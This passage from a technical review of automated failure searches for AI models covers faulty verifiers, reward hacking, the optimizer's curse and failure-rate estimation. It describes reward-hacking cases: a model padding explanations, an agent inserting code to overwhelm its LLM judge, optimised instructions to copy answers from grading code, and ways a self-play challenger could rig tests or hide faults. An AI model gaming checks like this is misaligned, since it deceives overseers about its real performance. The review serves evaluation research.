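These studies relied on other models to estimate the truth. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which a program can calculate it. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the researchers could compute which ones mattered in every case. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with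 various faulty verifiers and recorded both the true and the faulty rewards.

One verifier checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, but not whether they were all necessary. The model learned to pad its explanations, and late in training it named eight features for a decision that depended on three. By the end of training, the faulty reward had reached 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

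Among the other faults, random errors weakened the training but didn't teach the model a trick for raising its score. A verifier that checked only whether the model had stated the right decision soon gave every reply full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm.

A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the damage it will do. A consistent error in one direction is more dangerous, especially if the model can trigger it at will. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the kind of damage before training by giving each verifier pairs of sample explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that missed padding preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. The amount of damage was harder to predict and varied between repeated experiments.

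A verifier that reports failures too readily is dangerous in a failure search. A tester can check for this in advance by giving the verifier correct replies to questions that have unusual wording, several defensible answers or unnecessary detail, and counting how many it wrongly marks as failures for each type of question.

The generator's text may also interfere with the judge directly. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the agent, which then accepted wrong results. A judge in a failure search usually reads the generated question as well as the target's reply, so a generator could learn to do the same.

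### A measured gap between score and goal

A search can learn to exploit a score without training the model's parameters. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions, on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A strong language model reads the current instructions with some sample replies and their rewards, then proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps them if they raise the reward.

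The researchers gave each of three tasks a deliberately flawed *proxy reward*, the score that GEPA tried to raise, and a true reward that measured what they wanted:

- In the first task, the model answered exam questions. Half of them contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the proxy reward counted the hinted answer as correct.
- In the second, the model replied to users with delusional beliefs. The proxy reward favoured agreement if the user trusted AI and a sensible reply if the user was sceptical.
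- In the third, the model linked two words through a chain of common phrases and then had to criticise its own chain. The judge read the criticism too, so admitting a weakness could lower the score.

The table shows results for the instructions with the highest proxy reward. The exam-question results come from the version in which the hint was fake grading code.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of opportunities exploited |
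|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Delusional beliefs | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

All three results come from runs in which the researchers told the optimiser to look for reward hacks and gave it replies from a model already trained on the flawed reward. The table therefore shows how large the gap can become, not how often it would appear without such encouragement. On each of the last two tasks, only one of the nine runs without the suggestion to look for hacks exploited more than 60% of its opportunities. On the exam questions, the suggestion made less difference, raising the final proxy reward by an average of 0.06.

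Part of the gap also comes from the task design. A model that always follows the hints gets half of the exam questions wrong, so its true reward can't exceed 0.5. The more general finding is that the gap can't be seen from the proxy reward alone, since someone who saw only the 0.90 would have thought the instructions were excellent.

The problem was visible in the instructions themselves. Those for the exam questions told the model to find the answer in the grading code and "Select it regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy." When another language model removed passages like this, the proxy reward fell and the true reward rose. Searches that leave the generator untrained have the advantage that a tester can read what the search has learned.

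### Valid tests with little value

An accurate verifier can confirm that a test is sound, but not that it is worth running. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse how a capable problem writer could take advantage of this. In their system, one model acts as both the challenger, which puts bugs into real software, and the solver, which tries to repair them. Automatic checks confirm that each bug is real, for example by running tests that passed before the change and should now fail.

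The solver attempts each repair eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the challenger's reward is 1 − 1.8*s* when some succeed and some fail, −0.8 when all succeed or all fail, and −1 when the bug doesn't pass the checks. If *f* is the solver's true failure rate on a valid bug, the expected reward works out as

−0.8 + 1.8(*f* − *f*⁸).

This curve has the same shape as the expected score in Q-DEG, the search over robot scenes. It peaks at a failure rate of about 74%, which is a solve rate of about 26%. (Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at around 20%.) A challenger that can hold the solver at that rate earns the maximum reward even if the solver learns nothing. The paper describes several ways to do this:

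- The challenger can write a test that ignores the repair and passes at random 26% of the time.
- If the rules forbid random results, the test can calculate a pass or fail from the text of the repaired code. The same code always gets the same result, but each different repair is effectively a new draw. A special case can make the original code pass.
- If the challenger can't change the tests, it can add a random fault to the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find the fault.
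- The challenger can keep to one narrow skill and adjust the difficulty. With long multiplication, it can add digits whenever the solver improves.
- The challenger can join several problems of medium difficulty and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver succeeds on each of three problems 64% of the time, it completes the whole chain about 26% of the time.

The first three of these strategies work only if the challenger can write almost any code. Calculating the result from the code's text also requires that the solver's attempts differ, and hiding a fault requires that the solver can't unscramble the program. The narrow-skill strategy assumes that the solver eventually stops improving at that skill. The challenger also has to discover the strategies, and Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent challenger might not do so if it were unaware of its own situation.

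The analysis is theoretical, and the paper doesn't report that the challenger adopted any of these strategies during its 150 training steps. The solver improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems. The failures that did appear were simpler. When the instructions merely asked for bugs, the challenger tended to make trivial one-line changes. Including the solve rate in the reward also had almost no effect, perhaps because one noisy number carries little information about what makes a bug hard. Such a weak signal gives a search little guidance, though it is also difficult to exploit.

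Wei and colleagues recommend basing problems on large, varied collections of real code or documents, keeping the challenger close to its original instructions, and ending training before the challenger settles on one narrow kind of problem. They also advise against using this kind of training to improve a model's natural language unless the model keeps learning from human language, since two models can communicate well in ways that people wouldn't understand.

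*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of decline in practice. A problem writer produced mathematical statements for a solver to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The goal was to solve a fixed set of 3,323 problems. The writer received a higher reward for statements that the solver could prove only occasionally.

After a long run, more than 80% of the new statements had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or", compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these statements, and the computer confirmed the proofs, but practising on them helped it less in solving the original problems.

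To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues had the writer base each statement on an unsolved problem. They also added a "Guide", a copy of the starting model that scores each statement for relevance and clarity. The system multiplies this score by the reward for difficulty, so an irrelevant statement receives a low reward however hard it is.

The Guide kept the generated statements close to the original problems in length and style, but had little effect on the final result. The researchers projected that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. When they removed both the Guide and the link to unsolved problems, the generated statements gave no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, so most of the benefit came from that link. Leaving the writer untrained also kept it stable, but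 the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the writer could produce.

The Guide also depended on human judgement. The researchers read statements from a long trial run, noted their flaws, and instructed the Guide to give lower scores for such flaws. The Guide may miss flaws that nobody noticed in that trial, and Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems.

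*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to open-ended tasks, such as writing, where a judge model scores the replies. The task writer earns 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a penalty that grows with the number of similar tasks in the batch. A badly formatted task earns less than −1. These penalties discourage repetition and bad formatting, but they don't measure whether a task is worthwhile. The similarity measure compares only wording, and *Questioning the Questions* found that the same measure in R-Zero put mathematically equivalent questions into different groups.

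J-Zero also retrains its judge in every round, using pairs of replies in which one should be better because of how it was produced. The solver's reply should beat one from the task writer, which hasn't been trained to answer tasks, and an answer built from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt. The full system kept improving for ten rounds. With a fixed judge, it stopped improving after about three, and its final scores were 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended tasks.

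However, the retraining data weren't always right. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the answer built from subtasks in only 21.1% of the comparisons, and the share stayed below half until the fourth round. So retraining a judge can teach it new mistakes as well as correct old ones.

All three systems produce training problems, and their designers measure success by how much the solver improves. In a failure search the target doesn't learn, so those gains don't show how many more failures a tester would find. The distinction between a valid test and a useful one still applies, especially when the score is a plain failure rate, which rewards impossible tests. Tests with random results are a risk mainly when the generator writes both the problem and the checking code.

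Narrow tests are harder to classify, because the first few failures of one kind are still useful. Chains of problems, like those that Patel and colleagues built from school mathematics, can also be fair tests of long reasoning. But a target that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete an eight-step chain only 43% of the time, so failing the chain doesn't necessarily mean the target is weak in any particular skill.

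### Selecting lucky scores

A search can go wrong even if every test is fair and every verdict is correct. Suppose a target fails each of 100 inputs 30% of the time, and the search runs each input ten times. The chance that a given input fails at least seven times is about 1.06%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0106)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 65%.

On average, the best input in such a search shows a failure rate of 68%, although it is no harder than the others. If the tester runs it ten more times, the expected number of failures is three.

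*Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this the "optimizer's curse": the option with the best of many noisy estimates tends to turn out worse than its estimate. Something similar happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the value most. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

Running all 100 inputs 100 times each would bring the best score down to a little over 40%, but it would take 10,000 runs. Running every input ten times and then running the ten best another 100 times each would take only 2,000. The tester should report only the results of the later runs, because they used the first ten runs of each input to choose the best ones.

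Selection still works when the inputs differ in their true failure rates. Suppose 90 inputs have a true failure rate of 30% and ten have 60%. On average, about five inputs will fail at least seven of their ten runs, and about four of those will be from the harder group. The search has found mostly the right inputs, but their average score of about 75% overstates their average true failure rate, which is about 54%.

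A lucky score can also keep better inputs out of the archive. In the quality-diversity searches described earlier, a new input replaces a stored one only if it scores higher. If an input with a true rate of 30% entered the archive with a score of 70%, a new input with a true rate of 60% would have only a 17% chance of beating it in ten runs. Rerunning the stored input before each comparison and averaging the results would gradually remove this advantage.

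### Which defences work against which problem

The table compares five common defences.

| Defence | Verifier's mistakes | Unfair or pointless tests | Lucky scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate final evaluator | Catches mistakes it doesn't share | Helps only if it also judges usefulness | Helps only with fresh replies |
| Fresh runs | No help | No help | Works well |
| Several verifiers | Catch mistakes they don't share | Help only if one judges usefulness | No help if they judge the same replies |
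| Changing the score | Fixes known mistakes | Discourages known types | No help without more runs |
| Human review | Works if reviewers have the time and knowledge | Works best | No help without fresh runs |

A separate evaluator is most useful when it plays no part in the search. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with one verifier and measured their progress with a panel of stronger ones. When GPT-4o-mini was the training verifier, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the two sets of scores stayed close together. The difference also appeared on a separate medical test, where performance with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

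One check during the search isn't enough, because the problem can appear late. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes cases in which a model could modify its own verifier. Early attempts to cheat failed and stopped, but the model later tried again and succeeded. However, if testers repeatedly check against the final evaluator and adjust the search until the results pass, they are optimising against that evaluator too and need another one for the final result.

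Fresh runs correct for luck but not for systematic errors. In the medieval trade example, the target would give the same correct answers again and the verifier would reject them again, so all 20 false failures would remain. They might even look more trustworthy than the real failures, because a wrong reference answer can produce a failure on every run.

Using several verifiers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two verifiers each report a false failure on 10% of correct replies, and the search counts a failure only when both agree. If their mistakes are independent, the rate of false failures drops to 1%. If they share half of their mistakes, the rate is at least 5%, and the search will favour inputs that trigger the shared mistakes. Verifiers that rely on the same reference answer will share all the mistakes that come from it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier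 work in which combining several reward models still left some errors.

Changing the score works well against a known flaw. The Gaia2 researchers stopped their agent's code trick by adding a check on the style of its output. But the change has to target the right flaw. In Biddulph and Carroll's word-chain task, the optimised instructions led the model to avoid honest self-criticism in 47% of cases. The rate fell to 25% when the model that edited the instructions had a description of this behaviour, and to 43% when it had only a general definition of reward hacking. After any change, a search also needs to rescore its stored inputs, since old and new scores aren't comparable.

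People are the best judges of whether a test is worth running, but they need enough time to check whether it is correct. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. A few minutes may be enough to spot a confusing question, but not a subtle error in a chemistry answer. A tester can save reviewers' time by doing the fresh runs first, then checking the results with a separate evaluator that has its own sources, and asking experts to study only the failures that remain.

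## What the discovered failures show about a model

A confirmed failure shows that the target model can fail on that input, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use, because the search selects inputs that make the model fail rather than a typical sample of what users send.

### Failure under search and failure in use

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the target fails on input *x*, *P*(*x*) the probability that an ordinary request is *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a test in the search is *x*. Then

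failure rate in use = Σ *P*(*x*)*F*(*x*)

failure rate under search = Σ *Q*(*x*)*F*(*x*).

Both are averages of the same function *F* and differ only in how much each input counts. Suppose the arithmetic model gets 62.5% of decimal-hours questions wrong and everything else right.

| Kind of question | Target's failure rate | Share of ordinary questions | Share of the search's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
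| Decimal hours | 62.5% | 1.6% | 80% |
| Everything else | 0% | 98.4% | 20% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1% | 50% |

The search finds a 50% failure rate while users experience 1%, and both figures are correct. Robot models show a similar gap. π0.5 failed 1.6% of the time on the default versions of its tasks, but 62% of the time in scenes that Zhao and colleagues took from the Q-DEG search and set aside for evaluation.

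A tester who knows both *P* and *Q* can use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate in use from the search results. The tester weights each failure by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), adds up the weights and divides by the number of tests. If the search above asks 1,000 questions, 800 are about decimal hours and 500 of those produce failures. Each failure has a weight of 1.6/80 = 0.02, so the weights add up to 10 and the estimated failure rate in use is 10/1,000, or 1%.

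The estimate is uncertain mainly because of the other 200 questions. A single failure among them would have a weight of 4.92 and raise the estimate to about 1.5%. Even with no failures among the 200, a true failure rate of 1.5% on such questions is plausible, which would put the overall rate in use at about 2.5%. If the search had produced only decimal-hours questions, no weighting could make up for the missing questions.

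*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on templates for school mathematics problems, with blanks for names and numbers and about 100,000 versions of each template. The search fills in the blanks at random, records which values appear in the failures, and uses those values more often in the next round. To stop any one failure from dominating the estimate, it also draws some problems from the original distribution. If those make up a tenth of the total, no problem's weight in the estimate can exceed 10.

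The method works well when failures are concentrated. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when the fraction of blue golf balls was 2/7. The model would correctly calculate that there were 84 golf balls, then give 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many model runs as the search to reach the same precision. This reduction matters because measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 directly, with a standard error of one in a million, takes about ten million runs.

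These estimates apply to problems drawn evenly from a template, which is not how real users ask questions. A problem also counted as a failure when the most common of several answers was wrong, so someone who asks only once would probably see more errors. The calculation also requires *Q*, which Kim and colleagues know because their search is a table of probabilities for each blank. *Q* is hard to calculate for a language model that writes freely, because it can phrase the same question in thousands of ways. A developer with access to real requests can instead sort a sample of them by failure mode, measure the failure rate on fresh examples of each mode, and multiply that rate by the mode's share of the sample. The result still leaves out undiscovered modes.

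Finding a failure does not establish how often it happens, even for a single input, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They estimate the rate with importance sampling, drawing replies from a copy of the model altered to fail often. If the copy learns only the most obvious way to fail, the estimate can miss the others. For failures rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do not use an altered copy. They allocate more of their samples to unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure.

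### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety, partly because of scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. If request *i* produces a failure with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure in *n* requests is

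1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If each request had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, 1,000 tests would find no failures 99% of the time, but a million uses would produce ten on average.

Jones and colleagues get more information from a test that finds no failures by estimating each request's chance of producing one, then extrapolating from the ten riskiest requests. In their model, if *p* is the riskiest request's chance of producing a failure, −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if *p* is 0.1% with 100 requests and 1% with 1,000, −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more drops of a third raise *p* to 4.6% with 10,000 requests and 13% with 100,000.

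When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But they assumed that future requests would come from the same distribution as the tests, so the forecasts can't account for kinds of request that the tests left out.

A search can reach some of those requests. *CART* (2026), a study of adaptive safety testing, replayed existing test cases and then used them as starting points for a search. The failure rates from replay and search differed most where the original cases had produced almost no failures. A model that appeared safe with the original wording could still fail when the search changed the wording.

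The search may also miss failures because its generator isn't good enough. In the image-question study by Jain and colleagues, the target with 8 billion parameters (8B) failed 23.5% of the questions that the 3B generator wrote about user interfaces and 50.0% of those that the 7B generator wrote. A tester who used only the 3B generator might have concluded that this skill was a fairly minor weakness.

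### Comparing models

A test built from one model's failures is unfair to that model. If two models each fail 10% of questions, independently of each other, and a search keeps 100 questions that the first model fails every time, the first will score 0 and the second about 90, although they are equally good. Pooling 100 such failures from each model removes this bias but can hide a real difference. If the second model failed only 1% of ordinary questions, the first would fail 110 of the 200 pooled questions and the second 101, which looks like a near tie.

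Searching against each model separately causes a different problem, because the generator adjusts its questions to the target. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o invent and attempt tasks, producing 1,330 distinct ones. They then gave the same tasks to the much smaller Llama3-8B, which did worse, especially on tasks with several steps. They warn that some tasks may have been far too difficult for Llama3-8B because GPT-4o had designed them for itself.

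In a new search, GPT-4o wrote tasks to suit Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B succeeded on 92.1% of its coding tasks, close to GPT-4o's 95.0% on its own set. Because each model had different tasks, these figures don't show that the two were almost equally good at coding. On puzzles the gap remained large, with Llama3-8B succeeding on 28.0% and GPT-4o on 70.2%.

The choice of generator can also affect whether two models look about equal or one looks clearly better. In the ProbeLLM experiments by Huang and colleagues, the failure rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 were only one percentage point apart when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, GPT-5.2's failure rate was ten points lower than Gemini's.

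The per-skill results from the image-question study need similar caution because Jain and colleagues trained a new generator against each target. The table shows failure rates on valid questions.

| Skill | Generator | 3B target | 7B target | 8B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained difference detection | 3B | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Adjacency relations | 3B | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
| Adjacency relations | 7B | 50.5% | 50.0% | 16.3% |
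| Sign recognition | 3B | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Sign recognition | 7B | 60.2% | 49.6% | 60.6% |

The drop in the first row suggests that the 8B target is much better at spotting small differences, but the generator trained against it may have been worse at writing questions on that skill. The evidence for adjacency relations (what is next to what) is stronger because both generators produced almost the same drop.

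The paper concludes that weaknesses such as poor sign recognition persist regardless of the target's size. That may be true, but the three targets answered different questions. If many signs were too blurred to read, or if the verifier misread them, every target would appear to have the same weakness. The skills in the table are also among the most extreme of more than 100, so chance may have exaggerated some of the differences.

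A fairer comparison can still use a different search for each model, as long as the results apply to the same distribution of inputs. Kim and colleagues did this by weighting their results. On one template, they estimated that gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%, which is 2.4 times as often, although both models were more than 99.9% accurate.

### Using failures to repair a model

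In the ProbeLLM study, Huang and colleagues trained two models on questions from the search, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. To preserve each model's existing abilities, they mixed questions it had failed with ones it had answered correctly. Performance on other error-prone questions improved as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 examples, then declined slightly with larger sets. The researchers suspect that the larger sets contained too many similar failures, which taught the models narrow patterns. Performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

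The error-prone questions used for evaluation also came from ProbeLLM, which often writes close variations on earlier questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from similarity between the training and evaluation questions. Training on the same number of ordinary benchmark questions would show how much the failures contributed.

Zhao and colleagues repaired their robot models by training them to imitate the shortest successful attempt from each difficult scene in which the robot had both failed and succeeded. They also added 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting. The table gives success rates before and after training, on held-out scenes and on the default tasks.

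| Robot model | Held-back Q-DEG scenes | Default tasks | Break-even share of difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 38.0% → 81.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47.2% → 69.1% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 10% |
| π0-FAST | 54.8% → 56.1% | 96.8% → 89.6% | 85% |

The last column is the share of scenes in real use that must be difficult before the training helps more than it hurts. It equals the loss on default tasks divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on difficult scenes. For π0.5, the training helps overall if more than about 6% of real scenes resemble those from the search. For π0-FAST, it would make the robot worse in most settings.

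Much of the improvement in π0.5 did not depend on the search. Training it on successes from scenes sampled at random near the default ones achieved more than half of the full gain, raising its success rate on the Q-DEG scenes to 61.8%. But this training also reduced its success rate on the default tasks to 85.6%, a much larger drop than with Q-DEG. The benefit of Q-DEG's training on other difficult scenes varied by model. In scenes from a search that maximised only the failure rate, it raised the success rate from 46% to 76% for OpenVLA-OFT but only from 55% to 58% for π0.5.

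The researchers also tested a version of π0.5 on a real robot arm, which had to reach for a bowl in the centre of a table or one next to a plate. They trained the model on simulated demonstrations, searched for difficult scenes in simulation, and retrained it on its successes. A comparison model received the same amount of extra training, but on the original demonstrations. In one task, the comparison model often moved towards an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, while the model trained with Q-DEG went to the bowl more consistently. This is encouraging evidence that repairs made in simulation can carry over to a real robot, but each model had only 20 trials per task, which gives a standard error of 11 percentage points at a success rate of 50%.

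A model retrained to fix its failures also needs a new search. The old tests focused on the original model's weaknesses, so passing them doesn't rule out new failures that the retraining introduced.

### Deciding which failures matter

A search can produce more failures than a team has time to repair. To highlight the surprising results from their search, Lu and colleagues first asked crowd workers to mark them. The workers marked about 37% of tasks as surprising, which would leave nearly 500 of the 1,330 tasks. The researchers then asked a model to predict what people would find surprising, but it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers considered striking. In the end, they chose the examples by hand.

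Their choices weren't always sound either. One task chosen as a surprising success asked GPT-4o to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The views show a block with a pyramid on top, but GPT-4o described only a pyramid. The task was also faulty, because the front view implies a total height of 7 units and the side view gives 5.

Surprise is a poor measure of importance. A rough way to rank failure modes is to multiply how often each occurs in use by the harm it does each time. If the arithmetic model answers a million questions and fails 1% of them, and each error costs $2 to correct, the total cost is $20,000. A single failure that wipes a payroll file and costs $50,000 to repair would matter more. *CART* accounts for some of this with a risk score based on a failure's severity, how far the damage could spread, how reliably the failure recurs, and how confident the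 judge is. The paper also warns that the share of a search's tests that fall in a category doesn't show how common that category is in use.

The harm a failure does also depends on where people use the model. In one failure that Lu and colleagues selected, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but not the third. The omission was harmless there, but it would be serious if the last step were removing patients' names from a medical file.
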